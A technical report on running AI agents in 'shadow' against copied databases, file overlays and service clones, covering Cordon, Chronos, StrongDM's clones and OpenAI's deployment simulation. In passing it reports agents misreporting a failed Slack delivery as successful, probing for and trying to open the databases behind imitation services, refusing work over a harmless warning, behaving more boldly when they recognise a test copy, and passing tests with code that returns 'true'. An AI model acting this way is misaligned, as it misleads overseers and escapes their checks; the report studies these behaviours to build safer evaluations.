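In a shadow run, the agent has to work in a copy of the database from the start. If the copy is only kept for recovery, restoring it also erases whatever staff entered in the meantime.

### Storing only the changes

A full copy of a large database takes hours and a lot of disk space, which would rule out a new one for every complaint. Copy-on-write avoids most of this cost. At first the original and the copy share the same storage. When somebody changes a block of data on either side, the system writes a new version of that block for that side and leaves the old one for the other. The extra space is roughly

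$$\text{extra space} \approx n \times b$$

where $n$ is the number of different blocks that change and $b$ is the size of a block.

Suppose a 200 GB database uses 8 KB pages, the standard size in Postgres, and an agent changes 5,000 rows, each on a different page. A full copy takes another 200 GB. With copy-on-write, the changes take 5,000 × 8 KB, or about 40 MB, before indexes and logs. If the same rows are stored together, 100 to a page, the changes take only 50 pages, or 400 KB.

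Small changes take more storage when blocks are larger. Some systems copy data in the storage underneath the database, in blocks of 4 to 64 KB (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026, *BranchBench*). At 64 KB, the 5,000 scattered rows would take 320 MB. If a change touches every row of a table, copying only the changed blocks saves almost nothing, because the system has to copy the whole table.

An engineer at fn2, a small company, describes building such a setup over a weekend with ZFS, a file system that can take instant snapshots. Each preview of a new software version gets its own Postgres copy in about 300 milliseconds, and nine running at once used 454 MB in total. This is one person's account, and he writes that he deliberately cut some corners. His system also starts from a prepared snapshot, so a company whose live database runs on an ordinary server would first have to make one full copy,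 update it regularly, and take its fast copies from that.

Postgres 18 can make an instant copy-on-write clone of a database on suitable file systems, but it requires closing all connections to the source first. The shop could not do this with its live database without interrupting the staff.

### How fast databases can branch

Ang and colleagues tested six ways of branching a database on five simulated jobs, such as developing software, cleaning data and searching through thousands of possible plans. In each job, agents repeatedly created a branch, changed it and ran queries to evaluate the result. No system finished all five jobs within the two-hour limit. The two most capable systems, Neon and a Postgres-compatible version of Dolt, failed for nearly opposite reasons:

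| | Neon | Dolt |
|---|---|---|
| How branches share data | A branch marks a point in the log of all changes and continues with a log of its own | The data form a tree of blocks, and a change copies only the blocks on the path to the changed rows |
| Creating a branch | About 25 times slower than Dolt, partly because each branch gets its own database server | Almost instant |
| Reading | Close to normal speed | Up to 4,000 times slower than Neon as branches and changes accumulate, mainly for queries over a range of rows |
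| Many branches at once | At most 20 live branches on the hosted service | All branches share one server, and total reading capacity stopped growing at four |
| Listing the differences between branches | Not available | Built in |

These results are less discouraging for shadow runs, because a shadow agent needs only one branch for each case. The most demanding jobs needed hundreds or thousands because the agent was trying out many alternatives. The closest match among the five jobs is the search for a transaction that caused an error. One worker creates ten branches one after another, makes 50 changes in each, checks the result and deletes the branch. Five of the six systems completed this job, and the sixth dropped out because its vendor had switched off the researchers' access. *Agentic Data Environments (2026)*, a later paper that draws on the same benchmark, notes that many systems took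 seconds or minutes to create a branch. That delay matters little if the shop creates the branch before the agent starts.

Other evidence suggests that demand for branches will grow. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks.

Ang and colleagues also assumed that nobody else was using the database. In a shadow run, clerks are always working on the live data while the agent works on its branch, so the shop needs to know whether the agent's queries slow them down. Neon's separate servers should help, because on a system where all branches share one server, a heavy query in the agent's branch competes with the clerks' queries for the same processor and disk.

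Copy-on-write can use a lot of extra storage when a job changes existing data. In the software-development job, which added columns and then filled them in for existing rows, Neon used 4.0 GB of extra space and Dolt 93.1 MB, even though Neon had completed only 25 of the 100 steps. Neon's storage statistics are coarse, and Ang and colleagues advise reading them only as orders of magnitude, but the gap is more than fortyfold. In the error search, Dolt still held 63.6 MB after the worker had deleted every branch, because it keeps the full history. A shop that deletes a branch containing customer records should therefore check that the records are gone.

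### Doing without a copy

Postgres itself can discard an agent's writes without copying the database. The application opens a transaction on the live database, lets the agent work inside it and rolls it back at the end. Only the agent sees its changes.

This can work for a task that takes seconds, but an agent that thinks for several minutes causes trouble because any row it changes stays locked until the transaction ends. If the agent marks the order as refunded and the clerk then tries to do the same, the clerk's screen hangs. Long transactions also stop the database from cleaning up old row versions, as Ang and colleagues point out. Even after a rollback, Postgres normally does not return numbers drawn from a counter, so each shadow refund would leave a gap in the shop's refund numbers.

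*Zeta-Lite* (2026), which describes a small database for agents that run in a web browser, lists three options for a database without branches. A developer can save the whole database and restore it after a failure, but saving gets slower as the data grow. Copying the needed rows into a scratch table and reconciling them by hand is prone to errors. Keeping a log of changes to undo amounts to building a database inside the database.

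### File layers and undo in NaSh

Some agents work mainly on files, such as program code, price lists or configuration settings. For files, the equivalent of a database branch is an overlay, a temporary layer over the originals. According to Turso, a database company that offers an overlay for agents, the system looks for a file first in the layer and then in the original folder. When the agent changes a file, the system copies it into the layer and changes the copy. When the agent deletes a file, the system adds a marker to the layer that hides the original. The agent sees one consistent folder, and discarding the layer undoes all its changes to that folder.

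In *NaSh*, Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025) decided against using overlays for their command line. They wanted users to be able to undo an operation long after it ran, because someone who asks for a result in ordinary language may not notice a mistake until much later. They found three drawbacks to overlays. Changes in an overlay are invisible to other programs until the user makes them permanent, and then the user can no longer undo them. Each operation the user has not yet accepted adds another layer for the system to search. Changes to special system settings do not take effect inside an overlay.

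Their alternative is the inverse overlay. The agent's command changes the real files, and the system keeps the old versions in a separate layer. To undo an operation, the system puts the old versions back. The system doesn't need to search these layers, so a long history only takes up disk space.

For a shadow run, the ordinary overlay is the better choice because the company wants the agent's changes to stay invisible, which Gyawali and colleagues see as a drawback. If an agent rewrites a shop's price list through an inverse overlay, customers see the new prices immediately, and undoing the change later does not cancel the orders placed in between. Layers also don't pile up if the company discards each one at the end of a case. The inverse overlay suits an agent that has passed its trial and works on live files.

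Undo in NaSh can also cause conflicts, as in Waghmare and Sufi's experiment, where a rollback wiped out another person's paragraph. Gyawali and colleagues suggest giving each file a version number so that the system can warn the user if somebody has changed the file since. Other conflicts are harder to detect. If one operation installs a program and the next installs another that needs it, undoing only the first operation breaks the second program.

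An overlay covers only files, so NaSh also runs the agent's code in its own network, user and process namespaces. A Linux namespace gives a program a separate view of some part of the machine. In an empty network namespace, the code can't connect to the outside world, and in a separate process namespace it can't see or stop other programs. The user can lift a restriction for a command that needs access, for example to download a dataset. The permission is all or nothing, so code allowed to download the dataset can also send an email.

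Gyawali and colleagues propose more precise control over calls to outside services. The shell could ask the user before making these calls, and combine several questions into one. Service providers could also offer an "undo" for each call and state its conditions, such as a time limit or a nonrefundable payment. The paper sketches a design and reports no measurements, and an undo function depends on every provider agreeing to build one.

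### Holding back outside effects in Cordon

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, that harmless steps can add up to a harmful task. In its example, an agent investigating an outage reads log files that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a message to a team's Slack channel. Each step is reasonable, but the message might reveal the key. A program that approves tool calls one at a time could let all of them through.

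Cordon therefore treats the whole task as one transaction:

1. It catches each tool call before the tool runs and links it to the task.
2. It carries out changes to local files in a "shadow state", a private version of the files. Later reads use this version, so the agent sees its own changes.
3. It puts outward-facing actions, such as messages, in an outbox. Each entry records the destination, the content, where the content came from and whether the agent has permission to send it.
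4. When the agent has finished, Cordon checks everything together. It then either makes the file changes real and sends the approved messages, or discards both.

Chen and colleagues express the condition as

$$\text{commit}(T) \Rightarrow \text{valid}(T, C_t) \land \text{staged}(E) \land \text{recoverable}(W, D)$$

Cordon lets a task $T$ take effect only if it is valid under the current constraints $C_t$, which are what the user wants, what the agent may do and the company's policy. The task's outside effects $E$ must also still be waiting in the outbox, and Cordon must still be able to restore the files that the agent has written, $W$, or deleted, $D$.

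This becomes a shadow run if step 4 always discards. As in staged mode in GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent can read back its file changes during the run, but not the outside effects it has requested.

The prototype's shadow state covers only files, so an agent that works on a database still needs a branch of that database. When the agent runs a command, the prototype first copies the working folder instead of using copy-on-write. It leaves out bulky parts such as the version history, but commands still start more slowly as the folder grows.

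For the main test, Chen and colleagues wrote 45 tasks by combining nine types of existing defence with five risks: writing to a sensitive file, writing to one through a command, sending out a secret, sending out something derived from a secret, and deleting many files at once. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Protection | Stopped before taking effect | Noticed only afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
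| None | 0 of 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Imitations of existing defences | 14 of 45 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 of 45 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect score calls for some caution because Chen and colleagues designed the tasks, Cordon's rules and the imitations of competing defences. Every task also contained a violation, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 45 as well. In separate tests, the agent solved 87.5% of τ-bench's customer-service tasks without Cordon and 90.0% with it, and it solved every task in a command-line set both times. Cordon therefore does not seem to interfere with ordinary work, but the main test does not show how often it would stop a legitimate task that looks risky.

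The rollback test is more useful for shadow runs. Chen and colleagues staged five failures in which an agent damaged a folder, then undid the damage in several ways and checked whether work could continue. Cordon discarded the changes in a median of 4 milliseconds, and all 15 checks succeeded. They also tried Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. Its ordinary restore command ignores new files that nobody has registered with Git, so it left a median of 73 differences, and all 15 checks failed. A more thorough Git cleanup passed 12 of 15 but did not restore changed file permissions. This is a good reason to let a shadow agent work in a layer that the company discards whole, instead of cleaning up with a general-purpose tool.

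Cordon's effect on speed depends on how people handle approvals. Including approval time, tasks took an average of 25.6 seconds without Cordon, 31.4 seconds when a person approved every risky action and 23.6 seconds when the person rejected them all. The rejected tasks were faster because Cordon stopped them early. In a shadow run nobody has to approve anything, so most of the delay would disappear.

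The outbox handles irreversible emails by not sending them, and no better solution exists. Once Cordon has sent a message in live use, it can only record it and avoid sending it again after a crash. Cordon also cannot control actions that reach the outside world without passing through it, for example through an unsupported plugin.

### A copy that grows old

A branch does not include changes made to the live data after the company creates it. If the agent works on a case for two days, it will miss any further message from the customer and any replacement parcel the warehouse sends during that time.

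Because creating a branch takes few resources, the shop can create a new one for every case. On a system like Neon's, it can also branch from a past state of the database. The shop could run the agent overnight on the day's complaints, using for each one the database as it stood when the complaint arrived. The agent would then start from what the clerk saw, without the clerk's later refund. Replit's setup kept about seven days of history, so a shop with the same setup would have to run each case within that time.

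Creating a new branch for each case causes a problem for agents that return to their own work. If the agent promises a customer on Monday to check an order again on Wednesday, Wednesday's branch won't contain the promise. One long-lived branch would keep it, but would lack every order placed since Monday. Copying the live changes into the old branch also brings in the clerk's work, so a complaint that both the agent and the clerk handled could show two refunds. The shop therefore has to decide record by record which changes to carry over, which is probably more work than setting up the branches.

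The copy also has to look like the real environment. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *SABER* that the same operation, such as resetting a database, can be routine in development and catastrophic in production. *SABER* tests whether coding agents pay attention to this context. Each run takes place in a fresh workspace on top of a shared set of base files. The agent's commands really change the workspace, and *SABER* judges both its actions and the state it leaves behind. Even the best of 13 models caused a harmful violation in more than 54% of runs. The 716 tasks contain deliberate traps, so this figure does not predict how often agents would do harm in ordinary work, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5.4, one of those tested.

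The distinction matters for a shadow run because a sensible agent should be more careful with live data. If the copied database has "test" in its name, the agent may delete records it would have left alone in production, and staff will wrongly count this against it. A cautious agent that recognises a copy may also act more boldly and appear more capable than it is. The copy should therefore keep the original's names, warnings and notes.

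Finally, a copy can itself cause side effects. If the shop starts a second instance of its order software on the copied data, it may find queued emails and send them to real customers. A separate network without a route to the mail server, as in NaSh's design, prevents this. Every copy also holds all customers' personal data.

### Several systems at one moment

Companies rarely keep everything in one database, and copies made at different times can disagree. Suppose the shop copies its order database at 10:00, the clerk refunds the customer and writes the refund number in the ticket at 10:02, and the shop copies its ticket database at 10:05. The agent then finds a refund number in the ticket but no refund in the orders. It may conclude that the refund failed and issue another, which would count as the agent's error although the mismatch between the copies caused it.

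Zhou, Mohoney and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos*, offer a way to branch several stores together. Chronos sits between the agent and the stores, which can include ordinary databases, a file system and a search index. It gives every branch a range of numbers and a reading point $f$ within it, and labels each version of a record with the range of points that may see it. A branch sees a version if

$$\text{low} \le f < \text{high}$$

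and the version does not mark a deletion.

Suppose the order record is visible from 1 up to 100. Chronos creates a branch for the agent that covers the numbers from 2 up to 50 and reads at 3, after which the shop's main branch reads at 50. Both branches read the same record, and nothing is copied. When the agent marks the order as refunded, Chronos labels the new version with the range from 3 up to 50 and leaves the old version visible everywhere else. The agent reads the refunded version, while the main branch, at 50, still reads the original. Because all the stores use the same numbers, creating a branch takes one step and captures them all in the same state.

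Queries ran 1.12 to 1.75 times slower with Chronos than in the same databases without it, and Chronos completed all five of the BranchBench jobs that the other systems had failed to complete. The computing team of an experiment at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, already uses Chronos, partly to give agents isolated data.

Chronos is hard to adopt for a shop with existing software because every query to the managed tables must go through it. To branch its live data, the shop would have to convert its live systems and accept the slowdown for its staff. It could instead load copies into Chronos and branch those, but it would have to take the first copies at the same moment, which is the original problem. If all its databases can branch from a past time, it is simpler to choose the same time for each, as long as their clocks agree. If an outside vendor runs the ticket system, the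 shop may be unable to copy it and would then need an imitation, such as the ones StrongDM has built.

### The refund in a copied database

Suppose the shop in the running example keeps its orders, refunds and tickets in one database and creates a branch for the complaint. Its software records refunds in that database, and a separate program, not connected to the branch, pays them out.

| Call | What happens | What the agent receives |
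|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the order | The query runs on the branch | Two charges of 80 euros |
| 2. Refund 80 euros | The branch stores a refund, and no money moves | A refund number |
| 3. Write the refund number in the ticket | The branch stores the note | Confirmation |
| 4. Email the customer | The application intercepts the call and keeps the text | A placeholder |
| 5. Read the order again | The query runs on the branch | Two charges and a refund with the same number |

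Calls 3 and 5, which failed with a placeholder, now work. The agent can check its refund, so an agent that checks its work no longer does worse than a careless one. The database's own rules also apply in the branch, including any rule against refunds above the original charge.

The refund number comes from the branch's copy of the counter, and the live database will soon give the same number to somebody else's refund. A reviewer who looks it up in the live system will then find the wrong customer, so the shop should mark the branch's numbers in its review records, but not in what the agent sees.

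In many shops, the payment service issues the refund number during the call. Call 2 then needs a stand-in as well, such as the service's sandbox. Somebody also has to write the stand-in's result into the branch so that call 5 can read it.

After the run, staff can compare the branch with the live database as well as read the agent's calls. The comparison shows whether the agent refunded the same order and amount as the clerk. It also shows changes that a reviewer might miss in a long log, such as an edit to a second customer's address. Dolt can list the differences itself, but on Neon the shop has to write the queries.

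Call 4 remains a stand-in because the shop cannot take an email back. If the agent later checks the ticket's sent messages, it won't find the email and may write to the customer again. To prevent this, the program that intercepts the email can also save it in the branch as a sent message, but the agent still won't receive a reply from the customer.

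## StrongDM's working copies of Okta, Jira and Slack, and what such copies cost to build

If an outside vendor runs the ticket system and offers no test environment, the shop can build a behavioural clone, which imitates the system but keeps its own records. StrongDM, a security-software company, described six such clones in February 2026. They imitate the employee login service Okta, the work tracker Jira, the messaging service Slack, and Google's Docs, Drive and Sheets.

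Other developers also need substitutes for live tools. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) gives three reasons against testing support agents on live tools at scale: the tools limit the number of requests, a test might change real customer data, and many tools have no isolated test environment. It instead uses a language model to write the tools' responses, as ToolSimulator does.

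### Why StrongDM wanted them

StrongDM built its clones to test code written by AI agents, not for shadow runs. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, describes a team of three, founded in July 2025, whose rules forbid people to write or review code. The team therefore needed another way to know that the agents' code works. Tests written by the agents were not enough, because an agent can pass a narrow test with code that simply returns "true".

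The team therefore wrote scenarios, descriptions of something a user wants to get done from start to finish, and often kept them outside the code so that the agents could not adapt them. It measures success as

$$\text{satisfaction} = \frac{\text{runs that probably satisfy the user}}{\text{all observed runs through the scenarios}}$$

Estimating a fraction takes many runs, and each run of this product uses several outside services because the software manages people's permissions across them. Thousands of runs an hour on the live services would exceed request limits, trigger the vendors' abuse detection and run up charges. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the clones avoid these problems, give every run the same starting conditions, and let the team test failures that would be dangerous on a live service. A team could, for instance, make the login service fail while the software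 is halfway through removing a dismissed employee's access.

### How the agents built them

Most of the independent detail comes from Willison (2026), who saw the clones on a visit in October 2025 and describes how the team made them in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*. The team gave a coding agent the full public documentation of a service's interface, and the agent wrote an imitation as a single self-contained program. An agent could then add a simple version of the service's screens.

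Jay Taylor, who created the clones, also said he used the most popular public client libraries as targets. A client library is ready-made code that customers install to communicate with a service, and Taylor's goal was for the clones to be fully compatible with these libraries. This is a useful check because the libraries were written to handle the real service's replies, so a library fails if the clone leaves out a field it needs. But the check can miss wrong results, since a clone that always answered a search with a correctly formatted empty list would probably pass.

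The last step was to compare the clone with the live service and fix the differences, which StrongDM says it did until it found no more.

### What carries over to a shadow run

In the refund example, a clone of the payment service would let the agent see the effects of its own writes, as a vendor's sandbox does. A clone also returns errors, which can expose faults that a placeholder would hide. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on imitations of Slack, Gmail and three other Google services. Two models, GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, tried to send a message to a Slack channel that did not exist, received an error, posted the message to Slack's built-in bot instead, and reported that the intended person had received it. A placeholder would have returned "status: ok" on the first attempt.

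Willison's screenshot of StrongDM's Slack clone shows invented employees introducing themselves with made-up skills. Such data is enough for StrongDM's permissions product and exposes no real person's information, but a shadow run has to start from the real complaint. The shop therefore needs a program that copies the customer's ticket, messages and payments into the clones before the agent begins. As with recorded answers, this exposes only the customers whose cases the agent handles.

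The clones also keep their records in memory, according to StrongDM's *Factory*. That suits short scenarios, but an agent that returns to a case days later needs a clone that saves its records.

Speed matters less, because a shadow run has only as many cases as the shop's customers bring, and the ability to stage failures matters more. The imitation services in *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li et al., 2026) return random errors on a quarter of calls. Every model in the paper's main comparison scored 100% on recovering from them, so plain errors are no longer enough to compare models. In Li's study of duplicate writes, a request that timed out and took effect later led frontier models to repeat an action. A clone can reproduce this fault by storing a refund, withholding the reply and showing the refund only after 90 seconds, but somebody has to program that behaviour.

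### Has it become routine?

McCarthy writes that a faithful clone of a major business service "was always possible, but never economically feasible", and that "what was unthinkable six months ago is now routine". The first claim is too strong as history, because companies were evidently already paying for simpler imitations by 2015. *From Network Traces to System Responses*, a paper from that year, describes a way of imitating services from recorded network traffic. It reports that an earlier version was already part of a commercial product, and that customers had used it for protocols the product did not otherwise support. These were imitations of single responses, which is less than a working copy of Slack, and their accuracy depended heavily on the settings. With some noise in the recordings, the imitation of Twitter's interface gave the right response 99% of the time under one setting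 and 22% under another.

The second half has some independent support. When Willison visited, the three-person team had existed for three months and had working demonstrations of about six clones, its own coding agent and a crowd of simulated testers. If nobody else helped, the clones took at most nine person-months, or about a month and a half each. The true figure must be lower, because the same people also built everything else. The demonstrations predated the models of November 2025, which Willison considers much more reliable at coding.

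StrongDM does not disclose how many requests each clone supports, how often its responses match the real service's, how many hours the work took, or what the model use cost. The only spending figure it gives is a rule of thumb that such a team should spend at least 1,000 dollars per engineer per day on tokens, the units in which model providers charge. At exactly that rate, three engineers would have spent 195,000 dollars over 13 five-day weeks, but that covers all their work, and the clones' share is unknown. Willison calculates that the rule adds 20,000 dollars a month per engineer, and finds the method far less interesting if it costs that much.

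Researchers have meanwhile built many imitation services. AppWorld (2024) had nine consumer apps with 457 tools and 750 tasks, though Li, Choe and colleagues note that it simplified the interfaces. *CUA-Gym* (2026) lists 94 imitation web applications, including versions of five of the six services StrongDM cloned. They are self-contained web pages for agents that look at a screen and click. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), which tests whether agents can follow long company manuals, comes closer to what a shadow run needs. Its imitations of Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Jira and the online-shop service Shopify store every message and ticket. Working imitations are therefore no longer unusual, but few projects have published a check of whether theirs behave like the originals.

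### What automatic generation really costs

The lowest published cost is about 8 cents per environment. Li, Li and colleagues generated 1,040 test environments in 18 hours for 80 dollars in model charges. They estimate that people needed 208 hours to write the 104 tasks of an existing benchmark, or two hours per task. They also claim that their method costs 13,800 times less, but at 8 cents per environment, that ratio would value an hour of a person's work at more than 500 dollars. The reduction in time, from two hours to about one minute per task, is a safer guide.

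Those 8 cents pay for one task, which consists of an instruction, some starting data and scoring rules. Each task costs little because the 1,040 tasks share 15 imitation services that already exist. If a task needs a missing service, the software designs an interface, writes a server for it, checks that it runs and asks the user to confirm. A payment service built this way is plausible but may differ from the one the shop uses.

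In *Tev* (2026), coding agents write a generator once and people review it. Each new environment then takes a median of 30 seconds of computing time and no calls to a language model. Similarly, in a shadow run, the shop builds the payment clone once, and setting it up for another customer's complaint costs almost nothing. The clone is therefore a poor investment for twenty complaints but may be a good one for two thousand.

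### The best published check of fidelity

Li, Choe and colleagues checked their imitations more thoroughly than most. They recorded 169 pairs of requests and replies from real accounts, sent the same requests to the imitations, and compared which fields the replies contained, what type each value had, and what else a change had altered. They then wrote 328 automatic tests and a script that repeats the whole procedure with one command.

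| Service | Methods imitated, out of all in the real interface | Recorded exchanges | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 62 of 67 | 33 | 39 |
| Google Calendar | 38 of 38 | 31 | 24 |
| Google Docs | 3 of 3 | 6 | 15 |
| Google Drive | 41 of 57 | 42 | 89 |
| Slack | 45 of 83 | 57 | 161 |

The comparison turned up 11 recurring kinds of error in the imitations, which were fixed, and 65 oddities of the real services. The most frequent error was that the imitation returned a complete record after a change, where the real service returns only a few fields. An agent on the faulty imitation can read a ticket's new status from the reply, but a live agent would have to look the ticket up again. An agent that forgets to do so would fail only in live use. Other imitations left out things that every real account contains from the start, or made the wrong change to a record.

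The table also shows that a clone can be useful without being complete. The Slack clone lacks nearly half of Slack's methods, and *HANDBOOK.md* uses only 12 Slack tools. These gaps don't affect an agent that only reads channels and posts messages. But an agent that can write its own requests may ask for something the clone lacks, and the resulting error doesn't show how the agent would behave live.

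The imitations still have no request limits, no delays and no other users. The lack of other users is a real gap for a shadow run, because the clerk is handling the same complaint. Moto, a widely used imitation of Amazon's cloud services, also copies the interfaces but not their delays or traffic limits, according to *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026), which used it to compare two versions of a banking system. Li, Choe and colleagues concede that they cannot confirm that simpler imitations would have produced different scores. Nobody seems to have run that comparison, so the case for paying for high fidelity is plausible but has little measurement behind it.

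One imitation's interface displayed the warning "Authentication is disabled". GPT-5.4, working in one agent program, refused 39 runs across 21 tasks because of it. In another program, the same model saw the warning and continued. A clone should therefore ask for a login, as the real service does.

Some agents also searched their environment for the addresses of the imitation services and tried to open the databases behind them, bypassing the interface. None succeeded in any of the 7,224 runs, because the agent's account lacked permission to read the files. In a shadow run, an agent that got through could read other customers' case records or change a refund without the clone's rules applying, so the clone should run where the agent can't reach its files.

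### The objection that a clone contains only what somebody noticed

Documentation is incomplete, and a coding agent can imitate only what is in the documentation, the client library or the examples it has seen. If the payment service silently refuses refunds on orders older than 180 days and nobody knows this, the clone grants them, the agent under test tells the customer that the money is coming, and the shadow run counts the case as a success.

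To address this, StrongDM keeps comparing the clone with the live service. Agents write both the product and the clones, possibly from the same documentation, so both could contain the same misreading and the product would pass every scenario. The comparison can reveal such a mistake because the live service does not share it.

How much the comparison proves depends on how many requests the team tried and which ones. If the clone and the service differ on a share $p$ of requests, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen requests reveal no difference is

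$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $n = 300$, this probability is about 5%, so 300 matching answers are fairly good evidence that the clone is wrong less than once in a hundred requests. But if errors are independent, an agent that makes 20 calls to a clone with a 1% error rate gets at least one wrong answer in about 18% of its runs, since $1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$.

The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble the agent's, but people choose the test requests and tend to choose what they already have in mind. By its own account, the banking comparison directly checked reading only with requests that had no parameters, and checked access rights only for reading. It also ignored identifiers and times because these differ in every run, so it would have missed any fault confined to them. A team may stop finding differences because few are left or because it has run out of ideas.

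Writes are harder to check than reads. The shop can safely send the same lookup to the live service and the clone. To compare refunds, it has to issue one through a test account or the vendor's sandbox, and either may behave differently from the live service. For example, a new test account has no old orders with which to check the 180-day rule.

Unlike StrongDM's scenarios, a shadow run lets the shop check the clone against real requests, which the clerk makes on the live service all day through the ordinary screens. If the service keeps a history of changes, the shop can repeat the clerk's refund in the clone and compare the resulting records. These are the right requests to test because they come from the work the agent is supposed to take over. If the live service refuses the clerk's refund on an old order and the clone accepts it, the shop has found a rule missing from the clone.

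### Where the integration cost comes from

The cost of building clones depends partly on how many systems the agent uses. Somebody has to get access to each system, collect its documentation and set up a place for its clone to run, even if the agent makes only one kind of request to that system. In *HANDBOOK.md*, the median task involves three outside services besides the agent's own workspace, and handling a customer complaint probably involves a similar number.

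The cost of copying each system depends on the requests the agent can make. For a read, the copy has to return stored records in the right format. For a write, it also has to change the right records, reject what the real service would reject, and produce any further effects of the change. Some of those effects occur in another system, so somebody has to build links between systems, such as the one from the payment service to the order database.

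Permission rules are easy to leave out of a clone, but they are often what the test is meant to check. In Google Drive, for example, sharing a folder also shares the files in it. Li, Choe and colleagues criticise earlier test environments for omitting such rules. In one of their own tasks, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite shared confidential contracts with a single call in all ten runs in which it had instructions for the tools. If an agent shares a folder of contracts on a clone without the folder-sharing rule, the clone still records the contracts as private, and the agent seems to have done little harm.

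A clone goes out of date when the real service changes. If the vendor adds a required field, for example, an agent that omits it will still succeed on the clone but fail on the live service. Li, Choe and colleagues refreshed their recordings within two weeks of their experiments, which is feasible for a one-off study. A team that runs an agent in shadow for several months has to compare the clone with the real service regularly.

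No published source gives hours for each of these parts, so the following estimate rests on assumptions that a shop should replace with its own. It assumes a shop that branches its order database and clones three outside services, for payments, tickets and email. The agent makes five kinds of read request and four kinds of write request. Coding agents write the programs, and the estimate counts the hours staff spend writing instructions, checking the results and comparing the clones with the live services.

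| Part | Assumption | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Basic setup | 3 systems at 8 hours | 24 |
| Read requests | 5 at 2 hours | 10 |
| Write requests | 4 at 6 hours | 24 |
| Link from payments to the order database | 1 at 6 hours | 6 |
| Program that loads each customer's case | 3 systems at 6 hours | 18 |
| Permission rules and refund limits | One block of work | 12 |
| Upkeep over three months | 3 systems at 3 hours a month | 27 |
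| Total | | 121 |

At 60 euros an hour, the 121 hours of work cost 7,260 euros before model charges, or about 7 euros per case if the agent handles 1,000 complaints. The work takes about 40 hours per system. That is well below the upper limit of a month and a half per clone from Willison's account, as expected, because the shop imitates only nine requests, while StrongDM was trying to imitate whole services.

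The hours for each request are the least certain entries. If writes took 12 hours instead of 6, the total would rise by a fifth. Leaving out a system saves more. Without the email clone, the shop avoids 31 hours of work, made up of one read, one write, the setup, the loading program and three months of upkeep. It could intercept outgoing emails and return a placeholder instead. The payment clone is harder to drop unless the payment company offers a sandbox, which the shop could use without having to maintain it.

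## OpenAI's simulated coding deployment: how real simulated tool results look

*ClawsBench* compared imitation services with real ones one request at a time, so it did not test whether a whole agent run in a harmless environment looks like a run on real systems. The closest published measurement is in OpenAI's June 2026 paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Most of the paper covers attempts to forecast how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT after release, but one experiment deals with coding agents, whose tool calls edit files and contact outside services.

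A coding trajectory can depend on hundreds of tool calls, and the files and services they used may have changed by the time anyone replays it. The researchers could not recreate that environment exactly, and they could not let an unreleased model act on the live systems. They had a second language model write the tool results instead, then measured whether a third could distinguish them from real ones.

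### Replaying a real conversation

OpenAI calls its method Deployment Simulation. To forecast how a new model $X$ will behave, the researchers start from conversations that people recently had with the current model, $Y$:

1. They choose one of the users' messages at random, keep the conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next turn.
3. An automated audit searches the new turns for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
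4. For each kind on the list, a language model acting as grader marks the turns that show it. The share of marked turns is the forecast, $r_c(X \to Y)$ for misbehaviour $c$.
5. After the release, the same grader marks real conversations with $X$, which gives the actual rate, $r_c(X)$, to compare with the forecast.

This amounts to a shadow run after the fact, in which the new model redoes part of some finished work and nothing it does takes effect. A turn is everything a model does between receiving a user's message and replying. A coding agent can make many tool calls in a turn and receives a result for each, so it has to deal with its own mistakes until the turn ends. The coding version needs trajectories from an earlier agent, as recorded answers do.

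### Four aids for the model that answers the tool calls

For the coding test, the researchers used about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' work with Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work. Its successor GPT-5.5 did the last turn again, and GPT-5.4 wrote the results of the new tool calls. AWS's ToolSimulator works on the same principle with much less information. OpenAI's simulator had four aids:

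- **The original trajectory.** If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, and if the call is merely similar, it can adapt the old result. It can also reproduce failures, such as a service that was briefly unreachable. The researchers consider this important because unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave.
- **The code as it stood at the time.** A container holds the right version of the repository, including files that the developer had not yet registered with version control. If a command needs no network or outside service, the simulator can run it there and return the real output.
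- **A database of past calls and results.** The simulator can search other conversations for examples of what a tool usually returns.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned.

Because of the container, much of the environment is real. If the agent edits a file and then runs the project's tests, the tests can run on the edited file. The agent then sees its own changes through real files, and the simulator only has to generate what lies outside them.

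The refund example shows why the aids work better together. Suppose the shop replays the complaint about the double charge a week after an earlier agent settled it. A read-only connection to the live order database would by then show the refund at call 1, so the new agent would find nothing to do. The simulator can instead return the order from the original trajectory, with two charges and no refund. At call 5, the simulator has to work out from the whole run that the order now shows the new agent's refund. The shop could reduce this guesswork by branching its database from the moment the complaint arrived, which would do for orders what the container does for code.

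The original trajectory helps less once the new agent takes a different path, because the simulator then has to predict what the real tools would have returned.

### The realism test

To measure realism, the researchers gave a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the real conversation up to the cut, along with the real last turn and the simulated one in random order. The judge had to identify the real turn. The score is the share of pairs in which it chose the simulated turn. A perfect imitation would score 50%, because the judge could only guess.

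The simulated turn won 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. Each aid that the researchers tested raised the win rate by itself, and the gains appeared to add up.

OpenAI has published two other scores that help put these in context. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model in April, describes an earlier simulator that had only the code and the original trajectory. In its July report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI repeated the test with all four aids and a newer judge.

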